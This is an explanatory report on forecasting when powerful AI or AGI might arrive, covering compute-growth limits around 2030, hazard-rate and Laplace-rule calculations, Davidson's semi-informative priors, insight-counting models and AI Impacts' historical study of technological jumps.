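Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that people are most likely to discover more powerful AI while the computing power and labour devoted to the search are growing fastest. He therefore rejects the idea that if nobody knows when AGI will come, it is about as likely to come in one decade as in the next.

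When Todd wrote, effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, fourfold from more training computation and threefold from better algorithms. He expected this pace to last until 2028 and then run into several limits at about the same time.

Money is the most obvious limit. Todd expected a leading training run in 2028 to cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. The next tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars, and the one after that trillions. Electricity is another limit. At the rate companies were buying AI chips, the chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many, but Todd thought fifty times as many would be a huge challenge.

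The supply of researchers has limits too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. Because ideas get harder to find, the workforce has to keep growing, and eventually there won't be enough talented people to hire. Todd thought workforce growth would probably start to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI could do the work by then.

He therefore expected that between about 2028 and 2032, either AI would become good enough to pay for its own growth and help with research, or progress would slow. He thought the two outcomes were about equally likely, although his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day. He expected any slowdown to be gradual but large enough to substantially reduce the yearly chance of a breakthrough.

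Todd calculated that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about two and a half years, would take more than 14 years if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of tripling. That seems too long, because effective compute, the product of the two, would then grow 2.25-fold a year and the leap would take about seven years. Todd's figure is roughly right only if effective compute as a whole grows by 50% a year.

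Demski made a similar argument in the dialogue. He began with about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029, partly because AI companies had shown that they could change course by adding training from human feedback in 2022 and training in step-by-step reasoning in 2024. At one such change every two years, they would make only one or two more before AI could help substantially with research. By the end, he was unsure that one or two would be enough and had lowered his estimate to about 30%.

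If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2030, Demski expects the yearly chance of its arrival to plummet, because companies will no longer be able to increase their spending so quickly and because its absence will be evidence that the current paradigm doesn't work.

### Why delays would smear the drop

Tsvi asked Demski why his view wasn't like drawing from an urn every year, with a 10% chance each time. Tsvi accepted that the hazard rate could be high now and fall later, for instance because companies are quickly increasing their resources or are still exploring a recent discovery, but he objected to a sharp fall. He couldn't see why the only possibilities should be that AI needs one more large increase in computing power or that it needs decades of further work. It might also need a slight adjustment to the algorithms, several adjustments, or a substantial new idea, each of which would take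 a different amount of time.

Delays spread the probability further. New computing power may take longer than planned to come online, and companies may take time to apply it to the right problem. An insight may be hard to implement, or it may lead to smaller insights that each need more work. The decisive advance could therefore happen in 2029 but not produce powerful AI until 2033.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance of a decisive advance in each year from 2027 to 2030, if it hasn't happened yet, and a 3% chance in each year after that. In one version, powerful AI follows within the same year, and in the other it follows zero to four years later, with each delay equally likely. The table gives the hazard rate for powerful AI in each version.

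| Year | No delay | Delay of zero to four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 7.7% |
| 2031 | 3% | 8.9% |
| 2032 | 3% | 7.6% |
| 2033 | 3% | 6.1% |
| 2034 | 3% | 4.6% |
| 2035 | 3% | 3.0% |

Without a delay, the hazard rate falls by more than two thirds between 2030 and 2031. With a delay, it peaks in 2031 and doesn't fall to 3% until 2035. The delay raises the chance of arrival between 2031 and 2035, as seen from the start of 2027, from 9% to 22%.

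Demski replied that the sudden part of the drop would come from money and talent running out. He expected people to change their minds more gradually about how much computing power the current paradigm needs, or whether it can work at all. That change of mind can't produce a sudden drop, because each uneventful year is only a little more evidence that the paradigm doesn't work.

A commenter defended a distribution with two humps, one before 2030 and another much later. They compared today's abundance of money, chips and energy to a warm period between ice ages, when conditions may have favoured walking upright more strongly. One such period might be enough for a decisive change, but if not, several more steps might be needed. The commenter thought it reasonable to ask how likely it is that AGI is two insights away rather than one or many.

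Tsvi answered that he had no idea how anyone could estimate this. He thinks two humps would make sense only for someone who had a very specific method that ought to work and a reason to think that, if it failed, nothing like it would work either. He wrote that many people had confidently told him they had such a picture, but none could explain it when he asked.

The closest candidate is probably the plan to improve coding agents until they can automate AI research. The plan is fairly specific and may have clearly succeeded by 2030. But it doesn't meet Tsvi's second condition, because agents that fell slightly short in 2030 might succeed in 2033 with somewhat better training.

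Todd now gives more weight to this middle possibility. In his 2025 article, he briefly acknowledged that a more gradual slowdown or a conflict over Taiwan could push AGI into the early 2030s. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he made this one of three main scenarios. In the first, companies automate AI research within a couple of years. In the second, bottlenecks delay this until the early 2030s. In the third, the current paradigm reaches its limits and progress may stall for several decades.

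### How fast computing power can grow after 2030

Computing power is still growing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI expects its data centres to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. If they reach 12, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year over the previous two years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that growth in computing power, investment and energy can probably continue until 2030, although a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation or a shortage of chips or power could end it sooner.

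Some of the slowdown may come before then. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, larger projects take longer to build. xAI built its Colossus cluster of more than 100,000 chips in 122 days. A data centre that uses more than a gigawatt usually takes one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion will take four or five.

Training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training runs stop being worthwhile beyond about nine months and that leading models will reach this limit around 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so growth will slow once runs reach this limit unless companies use even more chips at once.

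For the period after 2030, Demski relied on Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*. Nesov thinks that unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding can't keep growing at the current pace. Repeating this decade's growth in training computation would then take until about 2050. When a reader worked through the figures with him, Nesov accepted that 2045 might be more accurate. The table converts both dates into growth rates. Its last column compares how quickly computing power multiplies at each rate with the pace from 2022 to 2028.

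| Period | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase | Pace compared with 2022 to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2028 | 3.55-fold | 1.8 years | 100% |
| After 2028, if growth repeats by 2045 | 1.55-fold | 5.3 years | 35% |
| After 2028, if growth repeats by 2050 | 1.4-fold | 6.8 years | 27% |

How this affects the hazard rate depends on why computing power matters. If new abilities appear mainly when companies train at a scale nobody has tried before, the chance of a breakthrough should depend on how quickly they reach new scales. A 10% yearly chance would then fall to about 3%. But if breakthroughs come mainly from trying out ideas, total computing power matters more than its growth. Researchers in 2035 would have far more chips for experiments than researchers in 2028, even with growth of only 1.4-fold a year. The hazard rate might then hardly fall, unless the remaining ideas were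 much harder to find.

Demski's estimates partly support the second case. He said that if training runs grew 568-fold by July 2030 and nothing else about AI changed, he would give superintelligence no more than a 10% chance by then. Most of his 30% to 50% therefore came from the possibility of new methods, which a slowdown in spending would reduce only indirectly. Companies would run fewer experiments and employ fewer researchers than they otherwise would have, but not necessarily fewer than they do today.

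These projections therefore support a fall of up to about two thirds in the yearly chance over several years around 2030, but not a fall to almost nothing. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 10% a year now could reasonably use 3% to 7% for the mid-2030s, which would still leave a good deal of probability for later decades.

Investors could make the fall steeper by losing confidence. Nesov expects a painful contraction in investment early in the 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level, rather than gentle growth throughout the decade. But he expects this in a scenario where AI has disappointed commercially, and sales so far point the other way. Todd told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, and that in the first quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 80-fold. Revenue on that scale would let companies keep buying chips for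 longer, although they would still have to wait for power plants and chip factories.

A slowdown could even make the missing ideas easier to find. Tsvi has said that scaling distracts people, and that if it stalls, some of them will turn to the harder problem of how intelligence works. He therefore put more probability on AGI arriving in 2037 than in 2027.

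## How a yearly chance of a breakthrough becomes a distribution to 2100

People who think an AI takeoff requires a missing insight often say it could come in any year. To turn that into a forecast, they have to decide how likely a breakthrough is next year, and how that chance changes if next year passes without one. Two forecasters can both put the chance by 2100 at a little over 50% and still differ almost fourfold on the chance by 2036.

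### Adding up the years

A boiler lasts ten years only if it survives each of the ten, so its owner can multiply the yearly chances of survival. The same calculation works for a breakthrough. If h_k is the hazard rate in year k, then the chance S(t) that t years pass without a breakthrough, the cumulative probability F(t) and the density f(t) are

$$S(t)=(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t),\qquad F(t)=1-S(t),\qquad f(t)=h_t\,S(t-1)$$

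Counting from January 2027, the end of 2036 is year 10, the end of 2050 is year 24 and the end of 2100 is year 74. The table shows the results of the formulas under five assumptions.

| Assumption | Hazard in 2027 | Hazard in 2100 | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 21% | 52% |
| Same probability for every calendar year | 0.7% | 1.5% | 7% | 17% | 52% |
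| Hazard rising in a straight line | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.5% | 15% | 52% |
| Three insights needed, one found per decade on average | almost 0 | 7.4% | 8% | 43% | 98% |
| Unknown hazard, either 0.2% or 5% at even odds | 2.6% | 0.3% | 21% | 38% | 56% |

If the chance of a breakthrough is a constant 1% each year, the chance of none in the 74 years from 2027 through 2100 is 0.99⁷⁴, or 48%, which leaves a 52% chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2100. The chance that the first breakthrough comes in a given year falls from 1% for 2027 to 0.48% for 2100.

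Someone might call this forecast "uniform", because each new year brings the same chance as the last. But "uniform" could also mean that every calendar year gets the same share of probability, as seen from today. If the total by 2100 stays at 52%, each of the 74 years gets a share c of about 0.71%. The chance by 2036 is then 7% instead of 9.6%, and the hazard rate has to rise:

$$h_t=\frac{c}{1-(t-1)\,c}$$

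By the start of 2100, the chance that no breakthrough has happened is 48%. The year's 0.71% share is about 1.5% of that, so the hazard has doubled. The same effect is stronger for a bus that is certain to come within the hour and equally likely to come in any minute. Someone who has waited 59 minutes knows that it will come in the next one. A forecaster who gives every year an equal share therefore needs a reason why a breakthrough becomes more likely the longer it doesn't happen, such as steady growth in research.

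A hazard that climbs in a straight line from 0.5% to 1.5% moves still more probability to later years, giving 5.5% by 2036 and 15% by 2050. All three forecasts reach 52% by 2100 because the total depends almost entirely on the sum of the hazard rates:

$$F(t)\approx 1-e^{-(h_1+h_2+\cdots+h_t)}$$

In each case the sum is about 0.74. The level of the hazard matters more than these differences in shape. A constant hazard of 3% a year, the low end of the range that seemed reasonable for the mid-2030s, gives a 26% chance by 2036 and about 90% by 2100.

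### When several insights are missing

Suppose, in line with Tsvi's view, that AI needs three more insights and that researchers find one per decade on average, at random times. If λ is the average number found per year, here 0.1, then

$$F(t)=1-e^{-\lambda t}\left(1+\lambda t+\frac{(\lambda t)^2}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying each of the three terms in the bracket by the factor in front gives the chances that researchers have found none, one or two of the insights. After ten years these chances are 37%, 37% and 18%, which leaves an 8% chance that they have found all three. That chance rises to 43% after 24 years and 98% by 2100.

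The hazard, which is the chance that powerful AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, starts near zero because all three insights would have to come within the same year. It rises to about 2% in 2037 and 4.5% in 2051. It never exceeds 9.5%, the chance of finding at least one insight in a given year, because at least one is still missing as long as powerful AI hasn't arrived. The most likely year of arrival is around 2046. Compared with a constant hazard of 1%, this forecast gives less probability to the next ten years and almost twice as much to the rest of the century, including those ten years.

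A forecaster can use a constant hazard without believing that only one insight is missing. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of finding an insight each year, and each one they find has a 10% chance of being the last one needed. The hazard is then 10% of 10%, or 1%, every year. Under these assumptions, the number of missing insights is uncertain. It averages ten but might be only one.

### Why quiet years lower the estimate

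These calculations assume a known rate of discovery. In practice nobody knows the rate, so each year without a breakthrough provides some evidence about it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of a breakthrough is equally likely to be 0.2% or 5%, which averages to 2.6%. Imagine 1,000 worlds, half with each rate. After ten years, about 490 of the 500 low-rate worlds still have had no breakthrough, compared with about 299 of the 500 high-rate worlds. A forecaster who has seen ten years without a breakthrough is therefore more likely to be in a low-rate world, and the average chance for the next year falls to 2.0%. After 24 years without a breakthrough, it is 1.3%.

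In general, if w_i is the initial probability of each possible rate h_i, the estimate after t quiet years is

$$\bar h_{t+1}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(1-h_i)^t\,h_i}{\sum_i w_i\,(1-h_i)^t}$$

The true rate stays constant in each of the 1,000 worlds, and only the forecaster's estimate of it changes. Demski and Todd expected a different kind of fall, in which a breakthrough itself becomes less likely.

A forecaster who ignored this learning and used 2.6% for every year would get an 86% chance by 2100. The correct figure is 56%, because there is about a one-in-two chance that the rate is so low that a breakthrough would probably take more than 74 years. Uncertainty about the rate thus creates a large chance of a breakthrough soon and a large chance of none this century.

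### Laplace's rule

The example used two possible rates for convenience, but the true rate could be anything. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced this problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assumed that every chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

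For a breakthrough that hasn't happened, his rule works as follows. After n failed trials and no successes,

$$P(\text{success in the next trial})=\frac{1}{n+2},\qquad P(\text{no success in the next } m \text{ trials})=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

The 2 in the first formula represents two imaginary trials before the real ones, one a success and one a failure. Without them, a forecaster would divide successes by trials and conclude that anything that has not yet happened is impossible.

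Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Researchers founded the field at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956. Counting each year as a trial, they had failed 64 times by 2020. The rule then gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

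Six years have since passed without a breakthrough, so the chance for 2027 is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. The rule now gives 12% by 2036, 25% by 2050 and 51% by 2100. A constant 1% yearly chance gives nearly the same figure for 2100, but the rule puts more of the probability early because its estimate falls with each year that passes without a breakthrough.

Davidson didn't trust these numbers. In 1956, the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting months instead of years as trials would have raised the ten-year figure to 99% for the same research. He compared the rule's general logic to guessing that a building that has stood for a month will stand for about another month. Buildings usually last much longer than that, just as ambitious research projects usually take much longer than a year.

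### Davidson's correction

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50% with a lower starting point. His formula for the chance of success in the next trial is

$$E(p)=\frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

where 1/N is the first-trial probability, the chance that the very first trial succeeds, and n is again the number of failures. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

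Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100. After 50 failures, the estimate drops to 1 in 150 if v is 1, to 1 in 105 if v is 10, and to 1 in 600 if v is 0.1. Davidson found the update with v at 0.1 far too large, because 50 failures aren't very surprising when the chance of success was only 1 in 100. He found the updates with v at 10 too small, and mostly used v = 1.

The first-trial probability affects the result most, and Davidson had only rough evidence for it. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which had taken a median of 75 years. After allowing for the fields that failed, he got a conservative estimate of 1 in 300, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century. Mathematicians had been resolving notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. He also reasoned that AGI should be less likely in any given year than an invention of any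 kind that transforms work and society. Such inventions have been very rare, so he put the first-trial probability below 1 in 130. He considered all these arguments weak and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value.

With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364, and AGI has a 4% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036. A first-trial probability of 1 in 50 gives 12%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. Davidson concluded that past failure is good evidence against a very high yearly chance, but that the long history of failed attempts doesn't by itself show that AGI is far off. Anyone who puts the chance by 2036 at 1% must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take many centuries, because the failures barely lower a yearly chance that is already small.

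The start date matters less when each year is weighted by its technological progress. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so Davidson's weighting counts all the years before 1956 as only 139 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, this gives a 5% chance by 2036, compared with 9% for a start in 1956. If every year counted equally, the earlier start would add almost 7,000 failures and reduce the chance to about 0.2%.

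One objection is that the chance of AGI can't have been the same in 1957 as in 2020. Davidson tested this by simulating a project that has to complete several steps in order, each of unknown difficulty. The yearly chance of success began very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. When he set this model and the earlier one to give the same chance of success in the first 100 years, their yearly chances differed by less than a factor of two after about 50 years. The difference was this small because the model with several steps contained no information about how many steps were left, and there might have been only one.

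If AGI needs several more solutions instead of one, the chance of AGI soon falls by a much larger factor than the chance of AGI within a century. Under Laplace's rule, one unsolved problem has a 20% chance of being solved by 2036. If AGI needs two separate solutions, the chance is 4%, and if it needs three, it is 0.8%. By 2120, the chances for one, two and three solutions are 61%, 37% and 22%. Tsvi and Demski's disagreement over how many ideas are missing therefore matters so much for near-term forecasts.

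### Counting research effort instead of years

A year when thousands of people work on AI seems more likely to produce a breakthrough than a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have done on AI and, separately, as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run so far.

He used percentages because he was unsure of the required effort by many orders of magnitude. If AGI might need ten times as much research as anyone has done so far, or a thousand times as much, one more researcher-year matters less when a million have gone before it than when a hundred have. With percentages, the number of trials in a period depends only on the ratio between effort at the end and effort at the start:

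$$\text{trials}=\frac{\ln(\text{effort at end}/\text{effort at start})}{\ln 1.01}$$

A tenfold increase in computation is 231 trials, whether it takes two years or twenty.

Davidson estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. AI therefore went through about two and a half times as many trials each year as a typical field. Counting researcher-years raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting computation raised it to 15%, because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more on them.

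Counting by effort concentrates probability in the years when effort grows fastest. Suppose every tenfold increase in computation has a 10% chance of producing powerful AI. If computation grows g-fold in a year, the hazard rate for that year is

$$h=1-0.9^{\log_{10} g}$$

The yearly hazard is 5.6% at 3.55-fold growth, the pace from 2022 to 2028 in Nesov's projection, and 1.5% at 1.4-fold growth, his slower pace for the years after that. If the fast pace lasted until the end of 2030 and the slow one followed, the chance of powerful AI arriving, as seen from today, would be 21% for the four years from 2027 to 2030 and only 15% for the next 14 years.

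The two ways of counting effort differ once growth stops. If the number of researchers levels off, their work still adds to the total, but each year adds a smaller percentage, so the hazard declines slowly. If nobody trains anything larger than the current record, there are no further trials and the hazard falls to zero, which can't be right because researchers could still find a better algorithm with the computers they had. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation used in AI research, but that was harder to measure and forecast.

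He also tried spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude of computation. The range ran from 10²¹ operations, enough to run something like a human brain for two weeks, to 10⁴¹, Cotra's estimate of the computation in all the nervous systems that evolved on the way to humans. He set aside 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than that, which leaves 4% for each of the 20 tenfold steps. As with equal shares for calendar years, the hazard must rise, from 4% for the first step to 17% for the last if all the others have failed. This version gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending on the largest training run reached $100 million by then, and 29% if it reached $100 billion.

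For his overall estimate, Davidson initially gave each definition of a trial a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI can never be built a weight of 10%. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020, just as years without a breakthrough shift weight toward the slow worlds. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%.

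Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives Davidson's full distribution as about 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. The cumulative probability rises by about 0.6 percentage points a year up to 2030 and about 0.18 a year after 2050, mainly because he assumed that spending on computation would stop growing in 2036 and that the number of researchers would grow more slowly from then on.

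### The Median Group's count of insights

If insights are what AI lacks, it might seem better to count them than to count years or computers. For a model first published in 2018, the Median Group, a research group, listed the important technical discoveries behind AI and used the list to estimate how quickly new ones arrive.

According to a 2023 Epoch AI review of AI forecasts, the Median Group counted the discoveries since 1945 that were at least as significant as long short-term memory, a 1997 design that lets a neural network retain information over long sequences. It fitted a straight line to the count and assumed that discoveries would keep arriving at the same pace. Users could then enter their own guess of the share of necessary insights already found, or use a Pareto distribution, which allows for the possibility that nearly all the work is still to come.

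In a Pareto distribution, the chance that AI needs more than k times as many insights as researchers have found is k^(−α), where α is a constant. If researchers have found n₀ insights and find r more each year, then

$$F(t)=1-\left(1+\frac{r\,t}{n_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

A small α makes the wait very long. If α is 0.2, for example, doubling the number of insights gives only a 13% chance of having enough, and a 50% chance requires 32 times as many. If the existing insights had taken 73 years to find, finding the rest at the same pace would take more than 2,000 years. The Median Group's settings produced a similarly long tail, which Epoch AI reports as 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median later than the year 3000.

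The weak point is the count of insights, because they have no natural unit. One person might list the transformer as a single discovery, while another might list its five or six components separately. Splitting every discovery into three wouldn't change the forecast, because both n₀ and r would triple, but splitting only some of them would. The count can also be uneven over time. People often recognize the importance of a discovery only years later, so a list made in 2018 would probably include too few recent ones and make the pace look too slow.

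The larger problem is that even a perfect list would contain only the insights researchers had already found. The user still has to guess how many are missing, and that guess largely determines the date. The straight line is also doubtful. Discoveries might slow down because researchers found the easy ones first, or speed up because far more people are now looking. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted them, they gave this one 3%, Davidson's 28% and Cotra's 50%.

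### What has changed since these models

Both models left out any evidence of how close AI is to human ability. Davidson did this deliberately, to find out what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that it hadn't yet succeeded. He recommended his figure as a starting point and expected readers to adjust it for what they knew about AI itself. In Epoch AI's review, most forecasters who took all the evidence into account gave medians between 2039 and 2060, while Davidson's model put the median after 2100.

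He also gave a simple way to update the forecast as years pass without AGI. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. It didn't arrive, so the lower figure applies if his other inputs still hold.

Computation has grown much faster than Davidson assumed in 2021. He took his projections of prices and spending from a draft of Cotra's report, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that both he and Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute. In his central case, companies would spend $1 billion on the largest training run by 2036, with computation 100 times cheaper than in 2020. Together these imply a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁷ operations. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵, and at Nesov's pace of 3.55-fold a year from 2022, the largest run would reach that size around 2027.

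Companies have carried out most of the trials he expected to take until 2036, without producing AGI, which lowers his model's chance of success per trial. But new trials are coming faster than he expected, which raises the chance per year while the growth continues. If growth slows after 2030, his method puts even more probability into the next few years than his original forecast did.

AI now does some of the research, so a forecaster also has to decide whether to count its work as research effort. At 11% growth, AI research goes through about ten trials a year. If AI did as much work in one year as all human AI researchers had ever done, that year would count as 70 trials, and the hazard rate would be several times as high even if no new people joined the field.

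So far, AI's effect on discovery has been too uneven to justify counting its work as equal to a person's. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a clear acceleration in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities, but not in the public record of algorithmic optimization. Language models contributed to two of the series METR examined, the records for training a small language model and an image classifier, but neither series shows a clear change in slope. METR found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January 2026 that a simple AI method beat the previous best result on every optimization problem they tried.

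METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before concerns work inside one company, much of which never appears in public records. But the difference between fields still matters for Davidson's method, because he used mathematical conjectures as one guide to how often hard problems are solved. His rate came from a time when only people were working on them. If AI speeds up mathematics much more than the search for learning algorithms, conjectures are a worse guide to AGI than they were in 2021.

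Forecasters have largely stopped using models of this kind for the near term. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the change. Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and later models, including Davidson's own work on takeoff and Epoch AI's GATE, added the effect of AI on research. The most recent forecasts start from measurements of what AI can do, such as METR's time horizon. If a measure of ability is rising steadily toward a known target, the yearly chance of reaching it is low at first and rises steeply as the target gets close, which a constant hazard can't represent.

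A yearly chance of a breakthrough still matters for dates earlier than the trend implies. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that automating all AI research before 2028 would probably require a fairly large breakthrough that put progress well above the trend. The paper predates the faster progress that prompted the November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues.

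Suppose today's methods stop improving by the end of 2030 without producing AGI, and the forecaster falls back on Davidson's formula, counting each calendar year since 1956 as a trial. The chance of AGI between 2031 and 2100 is then 16% with his first-trial probability of 1 in 300, and 36% with 1 in 50, the most optimistic value he took from the history of science. Byrnes, who thinks the missing insight will probably arrive by 2050, would give a much higher figure.

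## Whether past progress came in jumps or in small steps

A sudden jump in AI would be less surprising if other technologies had often advanced in jumps. To find out how often they have, the research group AI Impacts studied technologies from pyramids to chess programs in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

### Jumps in other technologies

The researchers began by asking for examples of sudden progress, partly on Facebook and Quora, and received about ninety suggestions (AI Impacts, 2019). They studied the more promising ones and found historical data for 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure.

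The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If an invention then lifts it to 800, the record has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They noted every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-defined trend.

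Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress. Twelve had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused these jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 |
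| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | about 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | more than 100 |
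| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Twelve of 38 trends is 32%, but the researchers chose trends they suspected had jumped, so they treat this figure as an upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looks at a wider sample of 50 technologies and finds signs of a big jump in 12. It assumes that a third of these jumps would prove to be real on closer inspection, which leaves four, or 8%, and adds that even this may be too high.

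*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years, or a 0.1% chance per trend each year. These jumps made up about 14% of all progress in the trends. Most progress therefore came in smaller steps, even though the trends were chosen for their jumps.

The jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

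An engineer can build something enormous if nobody minds that it is useless, but a sudden gain in overall value is harder to find. This fits Christiano's expectation that people seldom miss large, profitable gains. However, the telegraph and the superconductor show that useful technologies can also improve suddenly.

### The Atlantic flight and the atomic bomb

In 1919, the fastest way across the Atlantic was still a passenger liner, and liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the best liner. At the earlier rate of improvement, ships would have needed about 350 more years to reach that speed.

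Aeroplanes themselves had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners matched within six years. But no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the ocean, so none of this progress affected the record. When planes finally had the range, the record jumped, reflecting sixteen years of gains in speed.

Grace makes a similar point about missiles. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Anyone who had followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

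Byrnes's scenario resembles the flight, since his new kind of AI would attract attention only when it overtook language models. The flight shows that an enormous jump can happen this way without a sudden discovery, and that specialists can see it coming, although Byrnes expects very few people to be watching the right research.

The jump to nuclear weapons is harder to measure. Before 1945, explosives had improved over roughly a thousand years from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of the same weight of TNT, which is two doublings. The first atomic bombs reached about 4,500 times, another 11 doublings. At the earlier rate, those would have taken about 5,600 years, which is close to AI Impacts' figure of 7,000. If explosives had instead been improving in a straight line, the same jump would equal three million years of progress. The jump was huge either way, but its size in years depends heavily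 on the curve fitted to the earlier data.

Nuclear weapons look like much less of a jump when measured by cost. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to produce an explosion, though its cost estimates are very uncertain. Cost also doesn't capture the drop in the number of planes needed to destroy a city. In March 1945, hundreds of American bombers burned down much of Tokyo, and in August a single plane destroyed most of Hiroshima.

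The need for a critical mass probably contributed to the jump in explosive power, and Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with a reactor relies on the same kind of threshold. But Grace lists several other likely causes. Fission released a kind of energy that nobody had used before, a weapon was already worth a huge effort by the time physicists understood that it was possible, and the United States spent the equivalent of about $23 billion developing one.

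Christiano would expect a jump under certain conditions, including a sudden rise in spending like the one that funded the atomic bomb. The bomb is good evidence that a new physical effect can put progress thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend. It is weak evidence that a small team could do this unnoticed, because it required a vast project and came more than six years after the discovery of fission.

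The discovery of high-temperature superconductors may be the best parallel to a missing insight. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, in a class of materials that nobody had expected to superconduct. The next year, a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before the discovery, and it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

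Sharp changes in the rate of progress often accompany jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The printing press didn't produce a clear jump in the number of books, but the time it took for production to double fell from 104 years to 43.

### AI's record by the same measure

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in the contest's earlier results. Those results covered just two years, too short a period to be very informative.

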